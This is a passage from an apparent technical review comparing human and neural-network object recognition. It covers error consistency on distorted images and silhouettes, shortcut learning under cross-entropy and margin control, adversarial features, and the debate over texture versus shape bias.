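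Participants did the usual 16-category task as a game. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the participant then pointed to one of 16 pictures on a printed sheet, with no time limit. One group saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise on 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels. Some of the networks trained on large datasets matched or beat the adults' accuracy on distorted images.

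On the noisy images, agreement (κ) averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups (4–6, 7–9 and adult) and 0.127 between networks and people. Agreement between people rose as the noise increased, and agreement between networks and people stayed far below it.

The agreement between children and adults is striking because the children were less accurate and knew fewer of the categories. The youngest group recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, for example, while adults recognised 97%. The children had also seen much less than the adults, so similar errors evidently don't require similar amounts of experience, at least among people. Huber and colleagues estimate that the 13- to 15-year-olds had taken in about 779 million images, even if every eye movement to a new point counts as a new image. The network with the largest training set processed 7.2 billion during training, counting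 repeats.

Unlike the networks tested in 2020, these five agreed little with each other. Their average κ was at chance level without noise and never exceeded 0.18. The sixteen networks in 2020 had all learned from the same 1.3 million images, whereas these five had very different training sets. Their accuracies also differed widely, which limits κ. The high agreement in 2020 may therefore be specific to networks trained on the same data, not neural networks in general.

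The average of 0.127 also includes two networks trained only on ImageNet, which were much less accurate than people on noisy images, so it doesn't measure how closely the most accurate networks matched people. Some values of κ came from as few as 20 images that both observers classified, and only three adults took part in the noise experiment.

### Mild and severe distortion

The most human-like kind of network depends on how hard the images are. In 2026, Xu and colleagues used their scale of human difficulty to test 31 models from three families: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all the patches at every layer; and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text. They scored each model by averaging its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, relative to the human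 level.

On mildly distorted images, which people still recognised fairly well, vision-language models and convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers. On severely distorted images, vision-language models and vision transformers were about equal, and both were more human-like than convolutional networks. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and detailed results match the order given here.) No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

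The type of distortion also affects error consistency with people. Under mild blur, transformers had higher error consistency than convolutional networks, the reverse of the usual order for mild distortions. The error consistency of convolutional networks fell almost to zero under severe blur and severe noise, but they remained competitive with the other families under severely reduced contrast.

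Accuracy could account for part of the change in order, because a difference in accuracy still limits κ. Vision transformers are often more accurate than people on nearly undistorted images. If people get 85% right and a model gets 95%, κ cannot exceed 0.46. Under severe blur, convolutional networks may be less accurate than people. If people get 50% right and a network gets 15%, κ cannot exceed 0.30. The model families also differ in their training data, so the ranking can't be credited to architecture alone.

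Xu and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that models and people gave. On mildly distorted images, several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement. They suggest that mild distortion often creates a "false lead", a resemblance to one particular wrong category. A model can be misled by the same resemblances as people and still misclassify many images that people recognise.

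On severely distorted images, people shared these wrong answers less often, and convolutional networks shared very few of them. The two measures differed most clearly at low contrast. People still agreed strongly on which severely faded images they could recognise, but when they got one wrong, they seldom chose the same answer, probably because a faded image gives little hint of any particular wrong answer.

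### Where the wrong answers go

Caglar and colleagues analysed the confusion matrices from the 2018 experiments with distorted photographs to see how all the wrong answers are distributed, not only those on shared errors. They compared people with three older convolutional networks and with networks whose training included distorted images.

People's imbalances were broad and weak. For most pairs of categories, they confused one with the other slightly more often than the reverse. The standard networks had fewer imbalances, but much larger ones. Breadth is the share of category pairs with an imbalance, and strength is its average size:

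| Observer | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| Three standard networks | about 0.45 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 0.58 | 0.025 |

Errors are strongly imbalanced when a network gives the same wrong answer to images from many categories. On average, the networks' three most common wrong answers made up 63% of their errors, compared with 41% for people. If errors were spread evenly over the 16 categories, three answers would make up about 19%.

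The favoured answers changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 called many unrelated objects "dog" or "keyboard" under noise, but "bottle", "chair" or "clock" when a filter left only the fine detail. People's most common wrong answer changed much less between conditions. The network's errors would probably look strange to a person, because the answer depends more on the distortion than on the object. Someone who had seen a network's errors under one distortion would probably also struggle to guess its errors under another, although Caglar and colleagues did not test this.

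Overall accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the three standard networks averaged 50% to 52% and people averaged 56%, which is not a significant gap. Training on distorted images did change the pattern. In the last two groups in the table, the most common wrong answer made up about 15% of errors, slightly less than the 18% in people and far less than the 41% to 45% in the standard networks. However, their low strength partly reflects their higher accuracy of almost 80%, because a network that makes fewer errors has less room for large imbalances.

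The difference in strength is more trustworthy than the difference in breadth, because breadth grows with the number of trials. When Caglar and colleagues reduced the pooled human data to the number of trials that one person completed, its breadth fell to about 0.33. But the strength of each person's imbalances was between 0.024 and 0.043, well below that of every standard network.

Among 15 newer models, the six that the model-vs-human benchmark ranks as most human-like in error consistency had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. The human data contained about four times as many trials per category, so the true difference in breadth is probably smaller.

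Caglar and colleagues also tested three networks on distorted images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The networks' errors on each class were concentrated on the equivalent of about 4 to 24 wrong classes, compared with about 46 for a simulated observer whose errors were widely spread. Without human data for this task, we can't tell whether people's errors would be similarly concentrated. With 1,000 classes, sensible errors would also be concentrated, since a German shepherd, for example, resembles a few other breeds and little else.

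### General-purpose models on silhouettes

The newest results include models that are not dedicated classifiers. In August 2026, *More Accurate, Less Human* compared 45 models with the ten people who had classified the silhouettes in the 2020 analysis. It used half of those silhouettes, five for each of the 16 categories. Thirty of the models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, received each image with the list of categories and answered in words.

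The other fifteen were image networks. The researchers averaged each network's internal representations of the remaining silhouettes in each category, then chose the category whose average was closest to the representation of the test image, instead of using the network's ordinary classification output. This method therefore drew on examples of silhouettes. ResNet-50 reached 74% this way, compared with 54% on the full set in 2020, when it relied only on what it had learned from photographs.

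Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Only four of those reached the human ceiling for κ, and all four were general-purpose models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. The table compares them with some of the others:

| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 0.762 | 0.218 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.738 | 0.315 |
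| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.787 | 0.389 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.825 | 0.319 |

Some of the best models also shared people's wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer on 62 of the 80 silhouettes but gave people's most common answer on 65, so it made the same mistake as people on at least three. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate, partly because it recognised silhouettes that people did not. It was correct on 65 images but gave people's most common answer on only 55, so it was right on at least ten images where the most common human answer was wrong.

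With only 80 images, a few answers can change these results. If Opus 4.6 had recognised one silhouette that nobody recognised and missed one that everybody recognised, its accuracy would have stayed the same but its κ would have fallen by about 0.07. Four such changes would bring it down to the level of Opus 4.7. Klein and colleagues found that the confidence interval for a pair of observers was 0.2 wide with 400 images, and with 80 it would be more than twice as wide. The best score out of 45 is also probably somewhat too high, because the top of any ranking tends to include models that were lucky with the particular images. GPT-5.4-Pro, which only just passed the ceiling, gave no usable answer on six of the silhouettes, and the analysis left those out.

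The silhouettes and the individual human answers had been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Memorising the correct labels would not by itself explain a high κ, because it would help a model get right the images that people get wrong. Opus 4.6 also missed 18 of the 80 images, so it is unlikely to have memorised the labels wholesale. Memorising the human answers could raise κ, however, and the study did not test the models on new images to rule this out.

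Agreement with people did not rise consistently from one model version to the next. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all had a much lower κ than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 had a slightly lower κ than GPT-5.4. The intervals are wide, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

High agreement with people on silhouettes didn't carry over to other tasks either. In one task, the models saw three objects and had to choose the odd one out. Opus 4.6, whose errors on silhouettes resembled people's, made the same choice as people in 40% of cases. Always choosing the first object would have matched people in 39%.

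The six networks in the study that learned from labelled images are more relevant to the question of standard training than the general-purpose models. Five of them were within about eight percentage points of human accuracy, so a difference in accuracy can't explain much of their disagreement with people. All six had a κ between 0.20 and 0.37, below the human ceiling of 0.49. These values all come from the same 80 images, so they are not independent, but they agree with the results on noisy photographs. Classifiers trained on labels tend to fail on different images from people even when they are about equally accurate, though results from the best general-purpose models suggest that this is not true of every artificial system.

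## Why cross-entropy training favours features that people ignore

Networks and people fail on different images, possibly because they use different features. A feature is any property that a program can compute from the pixels, such as an animal's outline, the colour of its coat or a faint pattern in the grain of the photograph. People use only a few of these features, but cross-entropy training can reward a network for using any that predict the label.

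### What minimises the loss

For a given image, let qⱼ be the true probability of class j and pⱼ the probability that the classifier gives it. The expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σⱼ qⱼ ln pⱼ = −Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ + Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

The first part of the expected cross-entropy is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the image, which no classifier can reduce. The second part is zero when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise, so minimising cross-entropy with unlimited data should recover the true probabilities. The loss does not depend on which features the classifier uses to predict them.

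Whether the best classifier uses a shortcut feature depends on whether the shortcut adds information about the label. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of blurred dogs and cats. The outline points to the right animal 80% of the time. Coat colour does so 90% of the time, because most of the cats happen to be dark and most of the dogs light. If the two clues fail independently, the lowest possible losses are:

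| Features used | Accuracy | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 80% | 0.500 |
| Coat colour | 90% | 0.325 |
| Both | 90% | 0.252 |

The best classifier uses both outline and coat colour. When the two conflict, it follows coat colour, which is right in 69% of those cases. It will therefore label a pale cat a dog even if the outline looks like a cat's. More training or more photographs from the same source would not change this, because the classifier already minimises the loss.

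Now suppose the photographs are sharp and the outline always identifies the animal. Coat colour still agrees with the label 90% of the time, but a classifier that uses the outline can ignore colour and still reach a loss of zero. Many recognition tasks are closer to this second case, since a clear photograph usually shows what the object is. Yet networks rely on shortcuts in these tasks too, and the minimum of the loss can't explain why.

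### A shortcut that adds no information

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied the second case with artificial data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d input numbers:

x = (Bz, y, δ)

The first input is Bz, where B is a constant and z is a shortcut that equals the label y in 90% of the training examples. Both y and z are either +1 or −1. The second input is y itself, so it is a perfect stable feature. The remaining d − 2 inputs, δ, are random noise. The classifier is linear, with one weight per input. It computes a single score f(x) and answers +1 if the score is positive.

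Puli and colleagues trained this classifier with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples, with d = 300 and B = 10. It classified every training example correctly. On new examples in which the shortcut equalled the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. A classifier that used only the second input would have been 100% accurate on both sets.

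The training loss had fallen to about 10⁻⁹, so the optimisation had not got stuck. The classifier was right on about 90% of new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, but on only about 30% of those where the two disagreed, which Puli and colleagues call the leftover group. It got the roughly 100 leftover examples in the training set right by memorising their noise, which did not help it classify new examples.

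### The drift towards large margins

An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. With two classes, cross-entropy becomes

L = ln(1 + exp(−margin))

Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Once a classifier is right on every training example, doubling all its weights doubles the margins and lowers the loss again, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. Examples with small margins have by far the most influence at this stage. An example with a margin of 5 has a loss of about 0.0067, compared with 0.000045 for one with a margin of 10, and contributes a gradient roughly 150 times as large.

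Puli and colleagues rely on a theorem that Daniel Soudry and others proved in 2018, which shows that as the weights grow, their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Many sets of weights can classify the training data perfectly, but gradient descent favours this one, even though the loss contains no term for the norm.

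Using the shortcut can require a smaller weight norm than using the stable feature because the shortcut's input is larger. With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 training examples, a leftover group of 100 and B = 10, using only the stable feature requires a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared norm and gives a margin of 1 wherever the shortcut agrees with the label. But it gives a margin of −1 in the leftover group, so the noise has to add 2 to each of those margins.

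Memorising the noise adds little to the squared norm of the weights when there are many noise inputs. Suppose the noise weights are a small multiple of the sum of the leftover examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. These weights raise the margin of each leftover example by an amount that grows with d. Because the noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in any other, they change the other margins only by random amounts that grow with √d. If k is the size of the leftover group, adding 2 to its margins adds about 4k/d to the squared norm, or 0.04 here. Using the shortcut and the noise together therefore takes a squared norm of about 0.05, a twentieth of what the stable feature alone requires.

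The first theorem of Puli and colleagues makes this precise. It applies when the training set is large, the leftover group is less than a tenth of it, there are enough inputs relative to the size of that group, and B is large enough. With high probability, the shortcut then contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the stable feature does, and accuracy on new leftover examples is no better than chance. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, which is significant because researchers often attribute shortcuts to an excess of weights.

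But the theorem does not cover the run with 300 inputs. Memorising the noise of 100 leftover examples there would require a squared weight norm of about 4 × 100 / 300 = 1.33, more than using the stable feature alone. The proof also requires d to be more than 80 times the size of the leftover group, and in the run it was only three times as large. The run therefore probably does not show the maximum-margin solution. Gradient descent approaches that solution very slowly, and the classifier may still have reflected what it learned first.

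The shortcut has a large head start in this run. At the beginning of training, its weight grows eight times as fast as the stable feature's, because its input is ten times as large and it agrees with the label 90% of the time and disagrees 10% (10 × 0.8 = 8). The larger input then multiplies the effect of that weight by ten, so the shortcut's contribution to the score grows 80 times as fast. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a general condition for a simplified network: training learns the shortcut first if

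(strength of shortcut) × (2α − 1) > strength of stable feature

Here α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, and a feature's strength is how quickly training changes the model's output through that feature. With α = 0.9, the shortcut need only be 1.25 times as strong as the stable feature for the loss on examples that contradict the shortcut to rise at the start of training, while the loss on the majority falls.

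The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which solution training favours. According to *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025), ordinary gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest norm in the sense used above, while Adam, a popular alternative, favours the one whose largest weight is smallest. Adam's criterion gives an even greater advantage to a solution that spreads small weights over thousands of noise inputs. In the example with 10,000 inputs, that solution's largest weight is about 0.1, compared with 1 for the solution that uses only the stable feature.

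### Controlling the margin

If the problem comes from pushing margins ever higher, a different loss function might avoid it. The stable feature in these data gives every example the same margin, whereas the shortcut raises the margin of some examples and lowers that of others. Puli and colleagues prove in their second theorem that when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, any linear classifier with the same margin on every training example uses only the stable feature. The noise can't exactly cancel the shortcut's effect on that many examples at once.

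They therefore tried four losses that fall as the margin grows to a certain point, then rise. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score, λf(x)², to cross-entropy. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.18 and rises as the model becomes more confident. A second loss uses a logarithmic penalty, which grows more slowly. The other two change the margin before it enters the cross-entropy formula. One reverses the margin's effect beyond a threshold, and the other damps margins more strongly as they grow.

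On the artificial data, all four losses led to perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy. They also worked for a small neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, which stayed below 40% with ordinary cross-entropy. Weight decay, a more familiar remedy that shrinks the weights a little at every step, raised the linear classifier's accuracy only to about 50% at its best setting. Stronger weight decay lowered accuracy, probably because it penalised large weights more heavily and the shortcut needs only a small one.

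Puli and colleagues also tested the losses on two photo datasets. In Waterbirds, the classifier must separate waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, it must tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. Each combination of label and shortcut forms a group, such as waterbirds on land, and the table shows accuracy on whichever of the four groups has the lowest. The researchers chose the training settings first using labels for these groups and then without them.

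| Loss | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% |
| Squared penalty | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| Reversed margin | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% |
| Damped margin | 79.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 74.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy in every column. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and cross-entropy's result on CelebA with group labels had a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so that comparison is weak. The gains without group labels are more convincing on CelebA, and they matter more in practice because developers often don't know what the shortcut is. The best of these classifiers still misclassifies about a fifth of the images in its worst group.

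The training settings mattered as much as the loss function. With ordinary cross-entropy on CelebA, changing the step size and weight decay moved worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both make training too unstable to maximise margins, and so have a similar effect to the loss functions they propose. In the best run, the training loss stayed at about 0.4 in both the majority and the leftover group, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

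### Easy features and memorised exceptions

By design, the constant B makes the shortcut easy to use. The argument would have little bearing on photographs if real shortcuts weren't easier to use than the features that define a class. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

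In one experiment, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square on each image. The colour of each shape gave a clue to the class, but the square's colour was more reliable. Making the circle four times as large was enough to make ResNet-18 rely too much on the circle. The result was similar for photographs of birds, which a network identified better when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

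Hermann and colleagues also found that linear classifiers were nearly free of this bias. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose classifier was linear, but the two studies used different kinds of data. In Hermann and colleagues' data, even the better feature matched the label only 90% of the time, and there was no separate noise to memorise. The classifier therefore could not get every training example right, so its margins could not grow without limit. Cross-entropy then reaches its minimum at finite weights, and making one input larger doesn't change the best predictions. Puli and colleagues gave their classifier a perfect feature and plenty of noise, so it could fit every example in many ways.

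Networks with nonlinear layers showed the bias even without noise to memorise. A single hidden layer was enough to produce it, and it was stronger in deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues support this with a proof for wide networks with one hidden layer. When two features are equally predictive, a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to the more available feature, while a linear network is not. The proof uses an approximation of the ReLU network and assumes that the examples of each class are tightly clustered, so it does not establish the same result for every deep network.

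Availability is related to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones. For example, a network may first learn a feature that predicts the label through a weighted sum, even if a more complicated combination of inputs predicts it better. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a result of this kind for XOR, a task in which the class depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. But Puli and colleagues point out that learning the shortcut first doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later.

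Memorisation may explain why a classifier keeps relying on a shortcut that fails on some training examples. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) used similar artificial data, with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and five times as large as the stable feature. Without noise inputs, the classifier learned the shortcut first, then gradually switched to the stable feature because some examples contradicted the shortcut. With noise inputs, it memorised those examples instead. Its training loss then fell close to zero, which left almost no gradient to push it towards the stable feature. In these experiments, a shortcut was harmful only when the classifier could also memorise the exceptions.

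A large network can also memorise the exceptions in a collection of photographs, because every photograph has unique details. This may be why high training accuracy is such a poor guide to which features a network uses. Bayat and colleagues tried to prevent such memorisation with a helper network, which made predictions for images it had not trained on. The main network received a stronger training signal on the images that the helper got wrong. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 54.3% to 89.9% without any group labels. Margin control achieved a much smaller gain, but the two experimental set-ups differ, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

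Large margins are not the whole explanation either. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, replaced cross-entropy with the squared error, which penalises scores above the target as well as below it and therefore doesn't reward ever larger margins. They studied linear networks on data that form clusters, most of which fit the shortcut. If the cluster centres lie at distance 1 from the origin and at right angles to one another, the network's weight for the direction of a cluster has the size

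w = π / (σ² + π)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within the clusters. Suppose two large clusters hold 45% of the examples each and two small ones hold 5% each. If σ² is 0.5, the weights are 0.47 for the large clusters and 0.09 for the small ones. If σ² is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The large clusters therefore dominate when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as photographs do.

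Lim and colleagues also prove that the squared penalty Puli and colleagues used, when made very strong, gives a linear network the same decision boundary as squared error does. Margin control can therefore leave a preference for the shortcut in place. This is consistent with the second theorem of Puli and colleagues, which assumes a stable feature with exactly the same value for every example of a class. Real outlines vary, and no feature of a photograph is likely to give every image the same margin. This may be one reason margin control completely solved the artificial task but only partly solved the problem in photographs.

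### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The shortcuts discussed so far are visible to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs also contain predictive patterns that people can't see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, though to a person they look the same as the originals.

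"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as useful if it correlates with the label, and as robust if it still does so after the worst small change an adversary could make to the image. An animal's outline would normally be robust. A faint pattern across the pixels may be useful but not robust, because a tiny alteration can reverse it. Cross-entropy rewards both kinds according to how well they predict the label, so it gives no special status to features that people recognise, such as a tail or a pair of ears.

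To test whether such patterns predict the class, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog to any person might therefore be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images.

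The altered images might have contained faint traces of visible features of the new class, and later work found that this accounts for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment deals with this objection by assigning the new labels by a fixed rule, so that all dogs, for instance, might be labelled "cat". The visible features now predicted the new labels perfectly, but a network that relied on them would call a real dog a cat and fail the test. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was still 43.7%, so the network had learned invisible patterns that also occur in those photographs, even though visible features were available.

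*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that the predictive patterns people miss are typically small parts of larger patterns that people can interpret, not separate quirks of the dataset. For example, a network may respond to a fragment of fur texture where a person would notice the fur. Some adversarial examples may involve no predictive pattern at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular trained network. The relabelling experiments show that networks can learn from predictive patterns that people miss, but not that such patterns cause every strange error.

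Networks can also rely on a much cruder clue instead of the object. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added artificial clues to CIFAR-10 photographs, including a single pixel whose position or colour predicted the class. Although the object remained visible and each enlarged image had 50,176 pixels, networks came to rely on the one pixel when it was the best predictor. Using the pixel lowers the loss, which does not depend on whether a correct prediction comes from a pixel or from the object.

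People, by contrast, often miss the more reliable clue even when it is visible. In *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), adults learned to sort artificial figures made of coloured patches into five categories. In some experiments, the figure's overall shape was informative in only 80% of the training images, while another clue, such as the position of one patch or the colour of one segment, was informative in all of them. Participants mostly kept using the shape and overlooked the small clues. Many still failed to learn these clues when there was no informative shape, or when the researchers told them what kind of clue to look for.

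Convolutional networks relied on the other clues, and relied on them more as they became more predictive. Even a network that had earlier learned to favour shape did this, including when Malhotra and colleagues kept its convolutional layers fixed and retrained only the rest. Training data can therefore teach a network to use shape without giving it anything like the human reluctance to use other clues. The experiment doesn't show where that reluctance comes from. The participants had a lifetime of experience in which shape was usually the best guide, and a few hundred new figures may not have been enough to change their habits.

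### Loss, optimiser, data and architecture

An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that cross-entropy alone does not explain why classifiers use features that people ignore. They kept the loss the same and changed only the training images. For each original image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until a network trained to resist adversarial changes represented it in nearly the same way as the original. The new images contained mainly the features that the resistant network used. An ordinary network trained on them was accurate on normal photographs and fairly resistant to adversarial changes. It learned very different features from those learned on the original images because the new images contained different ones.

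Changing only the loss had a smaller effect in the experiments with photographs, usually between 5 and 19 percentage points in the worst group. Step size and weight decay could matter just as much. Architecture also matters, since Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks relied more on shortcuts when trained on the same examples. No study varied all four factors together on the same photographs, so their effects can't be reliably separated. At most, cross-entropy itself contributes a lack of preference for an outline over a pixel that predicts the label equally well. The data, the optimiser and the architecture largely determine which of the two a network uses.

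Removing a shortcut would not necessarily make a network's errors more human. Worst-group accuracy shows whether a classifier still recognises a waterbird on land, but not whether it fails on the same waterbirds as people. A network could stop using the background and switch to some other feature that people ignore. Knowing which features networks rely on after ordinary ImageNet training would help, but researchers disagree even about surface texture, the best-known candidate. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that local shape matters more.

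## Whether classifiers rely on texture, local shape or outline

The claim that networks prefer surface texture to shape comes mainly from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNN is short for convolutional neural network). Earlier evidence had suggested that texture might be enough for ImageNet, since a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so can't follow an outline across the picture, still has the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues had also found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But these images also look nothing like the training photographs, which could by itself explain the poor results. A fairer test needed more natural-looking images in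 which shape and texture indicated different classes.

### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues used a style-transfer program to make the cue-conflict images, which they later reused to measure error consistency. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. The textures came from 48 pictures, such as close-ups of fur. For objects without a typical surface, such as bottles, the texture pictures showed many of the objects side by side. All four networks in the experiment classified every shape and texture picture correctly. The program made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, and the analysis left out the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

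ResNet-50 assigned a 71% probability to "tabby cat" for the original photograph of a cat. For a version with elephant skin in place of the cat's fur, it assigned 64% to "Indian elephant" and almost all the rest to a lemur and a black swan.

Shape bias summarises such answers over all the images:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Ten people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The instructions to participants mentioned neither shape nor texture. Telling another ten people to ignore the texture hardly changed the answers, and ten people told to ignore the shape still chose it often. Huber and colleagues found that young children also favour shape, with the 4- to 6-year-olds they tested scoring 87.6%.

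Developmental psychologists use the same term for a different test. As *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) explains, the participant sees an unfamiliar object with an invented name, such as "dax", and decides whether an object of the same shape or one of the same texture is also a dax. This tests how participants extend a new word, whereas the cue-conflict test measures how they recognise familiar categories.

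Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture caused the texture bias. They replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on those photographs. The architecture can evidently learn to use shape, so the researchers attributed the texture bias to ImageNet's images.

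### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in these images also contains colour and pieces of contour. A "texture" made of many bottles presumably includes bottle outlines, so a network that labels the image "bottle" may be using small shapes.

Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, while the shape occupies only part of the image. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from all positions, so texture has an advantage regardless of any bias towards it. One of the original control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues supports this objection. When they cut texture pictures into the silhouettes of other objects and left the background white, people still favoured the shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker.

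The third objection is that the icons the human participants clicked on to answer may have biased them towards shape, especially when they were unsure, because the icons showed the outlines of the 16 categories. Participants who were given different instructions used the same kind of response screen, so their results don't rule this out.

People may also have avoided the textures because they couldn't identify them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. Agreement between participants, measured with a multi-rater kappa, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

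The networks' shape bias scores depend on which answers the analysis allows. When ImageNet-trained networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in an average of 4% of images and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the same networks to preselected classes on the same images, the averages were 20% and 30%. These figures correspond to a shape bias of 16% with all classes and 40% with preselected classes.

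### Removing one feature at a time

Even a perfect cue-conflict image would show only which feature determines a network's answer when two features indicate different classes. Burgert and colleagues instead tested how much a network depends on each feature in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture indicate the same class. They suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

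The experiment used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories. Cutting each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the tiles disrupted its global shape. Doing the same with a six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names, which avoided the problem with the icons, and could also click "not clear".

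The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each observer's accuracy on the original photographs:

| Observer | Less texture | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 89.2 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 98.7 |
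| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But in the same table, people lost only about 2% without texture. Texture may not be the network's most important feature, but it still depends on texture much more than people do.

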